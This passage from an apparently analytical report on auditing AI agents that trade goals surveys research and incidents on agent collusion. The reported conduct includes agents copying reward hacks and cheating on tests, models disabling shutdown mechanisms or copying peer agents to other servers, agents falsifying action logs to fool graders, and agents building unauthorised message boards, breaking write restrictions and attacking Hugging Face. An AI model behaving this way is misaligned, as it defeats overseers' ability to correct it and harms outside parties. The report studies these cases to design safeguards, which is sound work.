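Across models, the private channel reliably increased talk that looked like collusion, but the change in actions could easily be zero. The agents that used the channel did not dependably gain from it.

Even the talk may have been fairly innocent. On one of the rating scales, a score of 2 means "mild coordination that could be normal cooperation". In a private message that *Colosseum* gives as an example of unprompted collusion, one agent names the job it wants, says the job suits its skills, and suggests that its partner choose another so they don't duplicate work. On the public channel, this would look like good teamwork. The private channel also gave the two agents extra room to coordinate, and *Colosseum* acknowledges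 that the experiment cannot separate this from the effect of secrecy. An extra channel open to the whole team would have been a useful comparison.

One model, GPT-4.1-mini, did show a gain in actions. Its advantage rose sharply in the first ten versions, so the researchers extended its test to fifty. The average rise was 2.18, with a confidence interval from 0.07 to 4.30. But they picked this model because it stood out among nineteen, and the fifty versions seem to include the original ten, so chance probably inflates the result. Larger models tended to gain less from the private channel than smaller ones. Claude Opus 4.6 kept a low coalition advantage in all three tasks, even when told to collude.

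The researchers tried to make the tasks realistic but did not measure whether the models detected that they were being tested. A model that identifies a private channel as a possible trap may behave better than it would in real use. The lack of a reliable effect is therefore only weak evidence that agents in a real system would leave such a channel unused.

### Coalitions that receive instructions to collude

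When the researchers told the two agents to maximise their combined reward, the advantage rose in fifteen of the nineteen models, and the talk score rose by at least a point in fifteen. Most models will evidently try to collude when asked, but their plans often gain them little, a result *Colosseum* calls "collusion on paper". In one set of runs, two of six agents running on Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, discussed how to favour themselves and then gained almost nothing. They did no better when they could choose first, so they had not failed because other agents took the good tickets before them.

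Prompts that urged the coalition to deceive and manipulate others raised its advantage less than a plain instruction for its members to cooperate did. Across models, the increase in collusive talk correlated only weakly with the gain in advantage, and the correlation was not statistically significant. An auditor who relied only on messages might therefore spend most of their time on plans that failed.

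Success depended heavily on who belonged to the coalition. In the hospital task, the researchers compared coalitions that included the resource provisioner with coalitions of ordinary departments. They gave them one of three objectives and measured the regret of the whole team, on a scale where 0 is the best possible result:

| Coalition's objective | Team regret with the provisioner in the coalition | Team regret with departments only |
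|---|---|---|
| gain without lowering the team's total | 0.04 to 0.09 | near the honest level |
| gain at any cost to the team | 0.04 to 0.09 | 0.07 to 0.19 |
| lower the team's total | 0.16 to 0.30 | 0.07 to 0.20 |

Honest teams also scored between 0.04 and 0.09, so a coalition with the provisioner could pursue its own gain, and usually end up ahead of the outsiders, while the team's total looked normal. Adding up everyone's scores would not expose a coalition that takes a larger share of an unchanged total, though it does expose the three trades between A, B and C in the bargaining example, because each of those trades lowers the total.

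In the city, the provisioner's equivalent is any agent that controls something the others need, such as the floodgates or traffic signals. *Colosseum* recommends stricter access controls or independent checks for such agents. A governance layer could also take this control away from them and have a simple program carry out approved transfers.

The researchers gave these coalitions a lot of help, revising the instructions by hand over several rounds and adding detailed strategies for particular roles. They tested each setting on only five randomised versions. The results show how much damage a determined coalition could do from different positions, but not how often agents would form one.

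### Favours and false claims

One experiment superficially resembles a test of trading favours. Colluders in the software task offered other agents something they presented as a favour, and used it to ask for a choice that suited the coalition. The table gives the coalition's average regret, first without persuasion and then with favours, and lower figures are better for the coalition.

| Model | All messages pass through one agent | Every agent connected | Random connections |
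|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.6 → 7.4 | 4.7 → 5.6 | 4.3 → 4.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.2 → 3.8 | 4.3 → 9.1 | 3.6 → 2.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 7.1 → 6.7 | 4.9 → 5.4 | 2.2 → 6.1 |

Offering favours helped the coalition in three of the nine settings and hurt it in six. In the worst cases, both colluders claimed the same attractive ticket and were penalised for the duplicate. Most of the differences could be due to chance, because each figure averages only five versions and results varied widely between versions. For GPT-4o-mini in the first column, for example, regret without persuasion ranged from 0 to 20.

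The experiment also lacks the repeated interaction that makes favours valuable in goal trading. Each agent chooses only once, so it can't return a favour later or refuse to deal with an agent that failed to return one. Huang and colleagues' study of a processor queue, in which two agents moved each other forward, was small but is a better guide to reciprocity.

In the meeting task, colluders repeatedly announced that the same colleague was away all week. The more colluders repeated the claim, the more widely the other agents believed it, although the quality of the schedule suffered less than the accuracy of their beliefs. When each colluder instead lied about a different colleague, false beliefs often stayed rare in networks where agents could easily check with others. Agents that vouch for one another's figures could similarly mislead a governance layer that treats agreement as confirmation.

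### Two safeguards

The researchers tested two ways to reduce collusion. In the first, a language model read the private channel and posted any collusive exchange on the team's public board. Over forty versions of the software task, this audit lowered the average coalition advantage from 3.80 to 0.42. The confidence interval for the reduction runs from 0.71 to 6.06, so the audit almost certainly helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

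The coalitions in this test had instructions to collude, so it does not show how the audit would affect agents that coordinate without being told to. The auditor also had broad instructions to flag any private agreement about who takes or leaves which task, whatever the effect on others. If FloodCore and TrafficCore privately agreed which of them would give way, this auditor should flag the exchange even if it harmed nobody. This auditor suits a system whose rules require agents to record every deal, but it would not help decide which recorded trades are harmful, and it requires access to the private channel.

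The other safeguard gave every agent an unalterable record of the absent colleague's actual availability. Agents accepted the false claim in 8 of 40 cases without this record and in none of 40 with it. The colluders kept making the claim, so the record worked by making the lie easy to check. Goal-trading agents could check claims about road closures or gate positions in the same way. But such a record would not show how much flooding an open gate would have caused, and much of what FloodCore can demand depends on that estimate.

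### How cheating spreads through a shared record

Agents can also undermine a rule together without a plan or promise, by copying one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this with programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to write code tailored to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents could honestly submit correct code that failed or report the problem, or they could cheat by making the faulty test pass.

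In the team experiments, agents could open a shared file that showed what their teammates had submitted in the previous round. In most cases the file also marked each submission as accepted or rejected. These are the main results for GPT-5.6-luna, the model in most of the experiments:

| What the agent saw | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| the problem alone | 7% |
| only honest work by teammates | 4% |
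| a teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| an accepted cheat, with a line saying that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| a cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and almost always rejected | 34% |

The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little. But the jump after an accepted cheat is very large, and it appeared in every OpenAI model tested and in two small open models. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another team's work in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

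Agents cheated even without an example to copy. In the first round, when the shared file was still empty, 133 of 408 team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. The rule against cheating still applied, but many agents behaved as if this sentence had repealed it. Of 68 single agents given the sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that saw an empty file without the sentence.

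Two explanations fit these results. Agents may treat the acceptance mark as permission, or they may copy the cheat because it shows them code that passes. The effect of the single sentence supports the first explanation, because that sentence gave agents no code to copy. The second helps explain why so many agents copied cheats that the system had rejected. Both could apply to a trade record. If the governance layer approves a trade that diverts cars past a school, because no score covers the danger, any agent that reads the record can learn that such a trade passes and how to build one. kanaria007's plan to turn successful deals into templates would speed up the copying. A search for suspicious pairs of agents would find nothing, because the agents that copy the trade need not have dealt with one another.

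Warnings worked much better when the system had not already accepted the cheat. After an honest agent warned the team in a chat message, 20% of agents still copied an unmarked cheat, but 82% copied one marked as accepted. In a separate test without acceptance marks, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. With one warning, 12 cheated, and with two warnings, 2 did. A governance layer should therefore invite objections before it approves an unusual trade, because a later correction may not stop other agents from copying it.

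Replacing agents also helped. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The habit seems to persist mostly through the conversation, so a system could limit it by starting new conversations often and showing agents only the records they need.

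To study larger groups, Vaid built twelve networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, with no mark showing whether it had been accepted. On one problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated in 44% of cases and the rest in 2%. When the honest agents gave warnings, the share of cheats was 12% after the same three rounds. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. The spread of cheating therefore depends heavily on the task, so it is risky to apply these percentages to a city's trade record.

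Vaid counts 20,111 agents, but 16,129 of them are GPT-5.6-luna, and an agent that works for three rounds counts three times. In most experiments, the first cheat was planted. Every problem was rigged so that honest work could not pass, whereas an agent trading goals usually has legitimate deals available. A model that notices the rigging may report it because it suspects a test, so even Claude's perfect record does not prove how it would behave in real work.

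An experiment by Google DeepMind suggests that cheating can also spread without a planted example. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes how 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to solve 71 mathematics problems under a prompt that forbade cheating. Some learned to cheat anyway, and the cheating suddenly spread. Other agents tried to counter the cheating but had no tools to stop it. A goal-trading system could give honest agents such a tool, for example the power to suspend a suspicious trade until a person has reviewed it.

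Open-ended simulations produce more dramatic behaviour that is harder to interpret. 杨 reports in *AI模拟实验现失控行为* that agents developed a language that human observers struggled to understand, tried to hide their activity, and explored ways to survive deletion in 16-day simulations that the start-up Emergence AI published in September 2026. Angelo (2026), in *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows*, puts the number of simulations at eight, which is too few to estimate how common such behaviour is, especially since the company deliberately exposed the agents to phishing attacks and false information.

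### Agents that protect others from shutdown

An agent may also shield another agent from human control without being asked or getting anything in return. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes tests of seven models by researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz. Each model worked for a fictional company, where it either graded another AI agent or managed the server that held that agent's files. If the model did its job faithfully, the company would shut the other agent down. The prompt did not ask the model to prevent this.

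The researchers measured whether each of seven models inflated the other agent's grade, disabled the shutdown mechanism, copied the other agent to a different server, or behaved well only when it believed people were watching. All seven did at least some of this. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a good history with the other agent, and Gemini 3 Pro copied the other agent to a different server in up to 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly, and sometimes refused the task as unethical. The models also protected agents they had a bad history with, but less often.

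Critics have questioned both the explanation for the effect and its size. The researchers suggested several causes, including role play, patterns in the training data and an overly broad idea of harm. They also raised the possibility of "something resembling AI solidarity" (Rogelberg, *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, 2026). Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute, who did not take part in the study, called this idea "a bit too anthropomorphic" (AI News, *AI models lie, cheat and steal to protect other models*, 2026).

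A replication supports Wallich's caution. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* repeated the tests on five of the models and found the same general pattern, with more protection for agents that had a better history. It then replaced the other agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade. Across the four models tested this way, protection for the human and the AI did not differ significantly. A general reluctance to harm a colleague would explain that result, but loyalty among AIs would not. However, with 50 runs on each side, the margin of error can reach about 20 percentage points, so the comparison could have missed a moderate preference for AIs.

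The replication also shows how unstable the percentages are. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 points of the original figures, but Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When the original team ran Gemini 3 Flash again with the same settings, its results had changed too, perhaps because Google had updated the model. More reasoning increased one form of protection in Gemini 3 Flash and reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. In the Qwen3.5 family of open models, larger models generally protected others less.

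The test set-up may encourage the behaviour. Company files or stored memories described the two agents' relationship and summed it up as a trust score, such as 9.5 out of 10 for a good partner. In one task, the model graded twenty answers that the researchers had designed to fail. A model may treat such a scene as a story and play the loyal colleague, which would exaggerate the danger, or recognise a safety test and behave unusually well, which would hide it. Google DeepMind found that models in earlier experiments had resisted their own shutdown largely because the prompts stressed the importance of reaching a goal, and that the resistance almost disappeared without that language. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley and Santa Cruz study, told Kahn that its prompts contained no such language. That answers one objection, but the trust scores and the staged threat of shutdown could still have influenced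 the models.

Whatever the cause, the effect of history matters for goal trading because successful trades give agents a good history with each other. If HealthCore had to report on FloodCore after months of profitable deals, it might be lenient even if FloodCore offered it nothing. Tirole's remedy of making bribes costly to deliver would not help, since there would be no bribe. A city could instead assign the reporting to a checker that has never traded with the agents, and not tell it what will happen to an agent that fails.

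## What has been observed in deployed systems

In laboratory experiments, researchers usually provide the private channel or introduce the first instance of cheating. In the summer of 2026, agents at OpenAI set up their own channels, cooperated on a large scale and attacked an outside company. They were working on internal tasks, not for customers, and nobody had asked them to trade. But no goal-trading system is known to be in operation, so these incidents are the best evidence so far of how capable agents organise themselves outside the rules.

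### A message board among isolated agents

In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test that asks an agent to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another. The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had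 released to the public.

The trouble began with tasks that agents could not complete. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper that describes the test, and they believed a grader would also check how they got each answer. They therefore looked for a general way to deceive the grader, and attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack and could have submitted their answers at once.

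Agents had been leaving one another notes on an earlier message board since May, and in early July their activity brought down the internal service they used for it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the notes, and agents had a new board about a day after testing resumed. OpenAI's technical report adds that an internal team had seen some of this activity in late May. When an alert in June led responders to the message board, they decided not to stop the test. A governance layer can fail in the same way if its checks raise an alarm but the person who receives it doesn't recognise what the agents are doing.

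### Assignments, holds and vetoes

The agents had no appointed leader, but one agent came close to filling that role. It had the same task as the agent that started the board and a much larger budget, so it could work for longer. The first agent handed over its notes. The new agent then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Many of those agents passed on parts of their work. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to the new agent. When the attack on Hugging Face began, other agents took over as the main organisers.

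The agents developed rules to avoid ruining one another's work. An agent could own a shared resource, ask the others to hold off on using it, or veto a plan. In one case, one agent's file disappeared and its owner did not respond. A teammate had a backup but hesitated to install it, because the team had agreed that only the owner should make changes. The teammate looked up how the team had handled an earlier emergency, announced a countdown that allowed time for a veto, and then went ahead. When the owner returned, it thanked the teammate.

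The rules often failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and took their silence as consent. Others ignored requests to hold off. Anyone could post under any name, and after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 agents had published the keys needed to check their signatures, and they had sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent then acted on a signed message, apparently without checking the signature.

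In under a week, the agents built rough versions of many of the things that a goal-trading system needs, such as ownership, objections, precedent and proof of identity. This is somewhat encouraging for designers, because agents that invent such rules can presumably also follow official ones. But it also means that agents can organise a side agreement without the official system.

### Why some agents risked their own tasks

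Some of the group's experiments could end the run of the agent that tried them. The coordinator had recruiters look for agents near the end of their budgets and persuade them to volunteer. One volunteer announced its experiment and never reported back. Its transcript ends right afterwards, and other agents warned the group not to repeat it.

Another agent promised to run such an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. A second agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that it had little left to lose and that the result would help hundreds of others. The reluctant agent reasoned that going ahead was fairer, and appears to have run the experiment.

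Under the theory of repeated games, an agent whose run is about to end should break a promise that is against its interest to keep, because it has no next round. If agents keep such promises anyway, replacing agents often is a weaker safeguard than the theory implies.

But the sacrifice may have been smaller than it looks. Many volunteers had already seen the answer by illegitimate means and believed the grader would fail them whatever they did, so they would have expected to lose almost nothing by volunteering. Agents with more to lose were sometimes more careful. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment prepared an ambitious version for its own submission, then removed it minutes before finishing because it decided the risk to its task outweighed the benefit to the others. But at least one agent with a very large remaining budget agreed to a risky experiment after others urged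 it to.

Wijk and colleagues also had AI agents classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| learning about the grader or reaching it | 97 |
| finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| getting access or credentials for shared use | 66 |
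| opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| helping peers or the group, or returning a favour | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, but the gap between the top and bottom rows is wide. Nearly every agent hoped for something that might help with its own task. Concern for the group appeared in about a fifth of cases, which is enough to supply volunteers for experiments that needed only a few agents.

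### How agents reasoned about the limits of their task

The agents generally knew they were breaking the rules. The test's instructions told them to use only the specified weakness, and many wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task. Still, more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part. One justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it." Agents in Vaid's experiments similarly copied a teammate's cheat, although the acceptance mark there gave them a better excuse.

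Two agents also treated the group as an authority that could grant permission, which only people at OpenAI or Hugging Face could do. OpenAI describes one that stopped because it recognised that its next step would harm a real company's systems. Another agent then posted a "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. The second agent found some credentials and noted that the board had not prohibited their use.

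Group rules also occasionally restrained agents. One agent asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another vetoed this because it would manipulate a real person, and the first agent complied. OpenAI also quotes agents that read the board, called the activity unethical and declined to join.

No agent told a human, and a search of about 1,300 transcripts found only between three and six agents that considered it. Some thought reporting was not part of their task, and others saw no way to do it. The second reason suggests giving every agent in a goal trade an obvious way to reach a person and telling it that reporting is part of its job. This easy precaution would not have been enough here, because the agents that saw no way to report did not look for one.

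### Altered records and gaps in the evidence

Wijk and colleagues found that some agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions, in at least 96 transcripts, or roughly 7% of those examined. All the cases were small tests, and the agents' reasoning shows that the falsifications were meant to deceive the automated grader. The investigators found little sign of attempts to deceive human reviewers.

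OpenAI's technical report states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts unless the graders and monitors use a different record from the one OpenAI gave the investigators. Even if they do, the attempts matter for goal trading because a trade record that agents can write to, or that relies on their own logs, would need a copy they cannot reach.

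The investigation has other limits, most of which its authors state themselves:

- They spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. They say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions beyond what they note.
- They could not question the main model, which OpenAI had locked away.
- Whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances was outside the agreed scope, and so was how training produced the behaviour.
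- They accepted no payment, but they used about 400,000 dollars' worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also say that METR's need for good relations with companies influenced some judgement calls in drafting.

The investigation's most serious limitation is that AI agents did most of the transcript reading. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. It made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Wijk and colleagues did not notice it lying, but are not confident that they would have. The classifications of motive depend on this reading, but the basic facts don't, since the messages exist and Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own.

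To check how complete their evidence was, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent behind each one. They identified the agent in 99 cases using their final set of transcripts. An earlier set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected, covered only about 30% of the activity related to the attack. An auditor of goal trades could likewise start from evidence outside the trade record, such as messages or unexplained concessions, and check how much of it has a matching entry in the record.

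### Answers shared on a public wiki

In September 2026 the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, reported a second case in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 2026). They found about 18,000 posts by AI agents on public websites, most of them on an old German-language wiki for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

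These agents had to look up facts on the web and answer a series of questions, usually five, with very little time for each question after the first. OpenAI had let them read the internet but not write to it. They found a way around this and first posted in late May. In mid-June they began to address one another directly, asking for answers, pooling results and sharing ways around their restrictions. When a moderator began deleting their pages, one agent noticed that the deletions went in alphabetical order and made a backup page with a name near the end of the alphabet.

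Von Arx and colleagues say that the agents colluded, by which they mean cooperated to gain an advantage their developers had not intended. This definition is close to a rule-based one and requires no victim, although the wiki's moderators did have to clean up after the agents. The researchers could see only the posts, not the reasoning behind them, and do not know whether the agents were in training or under test. They believe this group of agents was separate from the one that attacked Hugging Face.

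Visitors from OpenAI's network first appeared on the wiki on 21 June, and the agents' editing stopped almost completely the next day. OpenAI disclosed the case only after the researchers had published their findings. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had historically treated such behaviour "largely as a research question". Eleven days later, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. Fortune (2026) reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, asked whether the episode proved that mandatory rules were needed.

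*OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes further finds by the Nightingale researchers. By 10 September, a group of volunteers looking for more cases had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, though OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026) cautions that most of these finds amount to a handful of posts and that much of the evidence has not been independently confirmed. The number of sites is therefore a poor measure of how common the behaviour is.

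### An outlier or a warning

In its public statement, OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world. In its technical report, published the same day, it called the incident an "outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals.

Outside commentators also disagree about the incident. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called it the first publicly known attack of its kind by an autonomous system and complained that few people were willing to face the implications. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, was more cynical, telling Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI's first announcement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He was criticizing how the company presented the incident, and the independent investigation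 has since confirmed that the attack was real and extensive. Import AI predicts that agents will improvise communication more often as they become more capable.

The wiki case suggests that the communication, at least, was not an outlier. The agents in that case had no software to break into, and their questions seem to have been ordinary ones with findable answers, but they still built a shared channel and used it to cheat. Several OpenAI researchers also told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. By contrast, only one attack on another company has come to light, and it did require unusual conditions.

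Ordinary products may be much safer than the models in this test, which OpenAI ran without the safeguards it gives customers. When it later added its standard instructions and software, the models' tendency to break into systems during the test fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI designed and ran this comparison itself after the incident, and describes the result as preliminary in its technical report. The comparison measured break-ins, so it does not show how much the safeguards would reduce quiet cooperation between agents. OpenAI also says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

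### Cooperation without much trade

Neither case involved goal trading. In the Hugging Face incident, most agents had the same goal of getting past the grader, and a method that one of them found would work for all. An agent that shared a discovery lost little and needed no compensation. FloodCore and TrafficCore differ because closing a gate helps one at the other's expense.

Explicit exchanges occurred but made up a very small share of the messages. Wijk and colleagues mention one agent that offered to run a helper program for another if the other did the same, and the second agent replied that its side was running. OpenAI writes that agents offered their expertise in exchange for help elsewhere. The investigators also noticed no free-riding, in which agents use the group's work and contribute nothing. If agents cooperate this readily without getting anything in return, an auditor who searches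 for a returned favor will often find nothing, because there was no exchange.

The incidents don't show whether an approved way to trade would remove agents' need for a hidden one, since no approved channel existed for these tasks. OpenAI's explanation suggests it might not. The company trains some models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it believes that they generalised from this and looked for partners even when the tool was absent. Some of those attempts then earned rewards in training, which reinforced them. On one training run, the rate of serious unauthorised communication rose sharply. If this explanation is right, training agents to bargain could also make them seek bargains without permission. However, this is a developer's interpretation of its own training runs, and an experiment that trained similar models with and without the tool would be better evidence.

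The agents' similarity probably helped too. Nearly all were copies of one model with the same kind of task, and they often understood messages without the context an outsider would need. Agents in a city would start with less in common if they had different goals and ran on different models. However, using different models doesn't guarantee that agents won't coordinate, since agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol joined the same board.

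The size of the group made the incident hard to analyse, but it also left a great deal of evidence, because the agents coordinated through tens of thousands of messages that OpenAI could later find. Two agents that agree to check each other's figures leniently might need one short exchange or none, and so leave little evidence.

### Petrol stations that exchanged no messages

The best evidence from real commerce that agents can cause harm without exchanging messages comes from German petrol stations. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied what happened after pricing software became widely available to stations in 2017. Stations must report every price change to a public authority, so the researchers had detailed price data. They did not know which stations used the software, because neither the stations nor the vendors published this.

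The researchers inferred from stations' pricing behaviour when they had adopted pricing software. A station that lets software set its prices should change them more often and by smaller amounts, and react faster to its rivals. The researchers looked for stations where such measures shifted abruptly at about the same time, and treated that moment as the date of adoption.

Simply comparing adopters with other stations could still mislead, because stations may have bought the software when their local market was changing anyway, and margins might have risen without it. The researchers therefore used adoption decisions at the brand's headquarters to predict whether a station would adopt, because those decisions are less likely to depend on conditions around one station.

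The effect on margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs, depended on the competition:

| Local market | Margins after adoption |
|---|---|
| one station, which adopts | no increase |
| two or three stations, of which only some adopt | no increase |
| two or three stations, all of which adopt | increase |

In an early version of the study, from 2020, the estimated increase in margins was 28% in markets with two stations that both adopted the software, and 9% on average for adopters with local competitors. Margins rose only where stations using the software competed with one another, which suggests that it weakened competition. If it had raised margins simply by predicting demand better, stations without competitors should have gained as well.

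In the early version, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. This would fit programs that slowly learn not to undercut each other, as Calvano's did in simulation. But the researchers could not inspect the software, so they could not show that it punished price cuts. Programs that match every cut within minutes could also make undercutting pointless without having learned anything. The inferred adoption dates also weaken the evidence, since a brand might have changed other parts of its pricing at the same time, though drivers paid more whatever the cause.

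The petrol programs were far simpler than agents that bargain in words, and they had no goals to trade, but the study shows how an auditor could detect harm to outsiders without reading the agents' messages. The researchers compared places with more than one program to places with only one. A city could make a similar comparison by introducing goal trading in some districts before others and measuring traffic, noise and flooding on residential streets in both. If residents fared worse only where agents traded, the city would have reason to suspect the trades, even if every trade had passed its checks.

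## What cartel enforcement suggests about auditing trade records

Companies that fix prices or rig bids keep their agreements out of the official record too, and competition authorities have spent decades looking for such agreements. An investigation can start with a screen, a statistical test for patterns in prices or bids that honest competition would rarely produce. Because a screen doesn't require access to anyone's messages, a governance layer could run one on a trade record without the agents' cooperation.

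### Looking for the bidder that always loses

Firms that rig bids decide among themselves who will win a public contract. The others often submit cover bids, offers designed to lose, so the tender looks competitive. Losing a single tender is not evidence of collusion, since most bidders in an honest tender also lose. A firm that keeps losing to the same rival for years is more suspicious.

Villamil and Kertész (2026), in *Recurrent losers*, built a screen on this idea and applied it to 200,065 public works contracts in the Philippines. The screen uses only the names of the bidders and the winner. It assumes that each of the $n$ bidders in a tender has a $1/n$ chance of winning, then calculates how likely one firm was to beat a particular rival as often as it did. Some of the 245,368 pairings would look odd by chance, so Villamil and Kertész set the threshold to keep the expected share of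 chance results among the flagged pairings to about 5%. They flagged 8,728 pairings. In one, two firms had entered 171 of the same tenders, and one firm won 164 of them while the other won none.

Official investigations offer a partial check on the screen. The public works department had referred three district offices for suspected bid rigging. Two of these were among the twelve offices where flagged pairs affected the largest share of contracts, but the third was close to average. All ten offices named in investigations or charges had flagged pairs, but so did about three quarters of all offices. The screen can therefore help investigators decide where to look first, as Villamil and Kertész recommend. It can't prove collusion, since a firm may keep winning because its costs are lower.

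A former official testified that losing contractors received payments known as *sahod*, or "salary". A secret payment to the loser is strong evidence of bid rigging, but in goal trading the loser is supposed to receive compensation, so an auditor has to check whether the amount was right and whether the deal left anyone outside it worse off.

### Thirty trades and one frequent loser

Suppose FloodCore, TrafficCore and HealthCore make 30 trades, and one of them bears the loss in each. TrafficCore bears it 20 times. If each agent were equally likely to lose, we would expect 10 losses, and the chance of 20 or more would be

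$$\sum_{k=20}^{30}\binom{30}{k}\left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^{30-k} \approx 0.0002.$$

If 20 losses for either of the other agents would have alarmed the auditor just as much, the auditor should triple this figure. Even then, only about three in 5,000 honest groups of three agents would show such a pattern by luck.

But the agents should not be equally likely to lose. Closing a floodgate diverts traffic, so TrafficCore may rightly bear most of the losses in storms. Suppose 24 of the 30 trades took place in storms, and that in an honest system TrafficCore would lose three quarters of those and a third of the other six. Its expected number of losses is then $24 \times 0.75 + 6 \times 1/3 = 20$, the same number the auditor found.

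Correcting for conditions can also reveal a problem that the simple screen misses. Suppose all 30 trades took place in dry weather, when TrafficCore should lose only one time in ten, but it lost 10 times. Equal odds would predict 10 losses, so the simple screen does not flag them. At the dry-weather rate, the chance of 10 or more losses is about 0.0005.

The auditor therefore needs to know what losses to expect under the same conditions, and past trades are a poor guide if the agents were already colluding. Villamil and Kertész chose equal odds partly because a firm's record of wins may itself reflect rigged tenders. *Swimming in Dark Water* (Imhof, Madies and Huber, 2026) describes how collusion distorted a benchmark in the Swiss canton of Ticino. Road builders there rigged virtually every contract from 1999 to March 2005, and the engineers who estimated what each job should cost came to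 treat the cartel's prices as normal. When the cartel collapsed, the lowest bids fell to about 30 percentage points below the estimates. A city should base its expectations on a flood and traffic model that the agents did not supply.

Even a perfect model of the agents' losses would leave out anyone whose interests aren't scored. If all 30 trades send cars through sectors 8 and 9, the residents there lose every time, but the record can still show that the three agents got fair shares.

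### A cartel that imitated competition

The Ticino cartel had a written agreement of thirteen articles and held weekly meetings. It tended to give each contract to a firm that was close to the site and had little other work, often the one that would have won in honest bidding. The other firms submitted higher cover bids, ranked roughly in order of their costs. The firms did not pay each other, but one that broke the agreement risked losing its supply of asphalt.

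Imhof and colleagues applied two standard tests to pairs of firms in this cartel, which had raised prices by an estimated 45% or more. One checks whether a firm's bid helps predict a rival's bid after allowing for costs, and the other checks whether firms respond to costs in the same way. Of 103 pairs, the first test flagged 17 and the second flagged 34, while 43 pairs passed both. The second test flagged a larger share of pairs after the cartel had collapsed, though there were few tenders to test by then.

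FloodCore and TrafficCore could collude in the same way, by letting the weather decide who gives way, as an honest system would, and inflating the compensation. A count of losses would look right even after correcting for storms. The auditor would have to test the size of each repayment, but kanaria007's ledger does not state it.

The estimate of the overcharge came from comparing 183 tenders during the cartel with 40 after it. A city could make a similar comparison by suspending trades for short, randomly chosen periods and comparing each district with and without trading.

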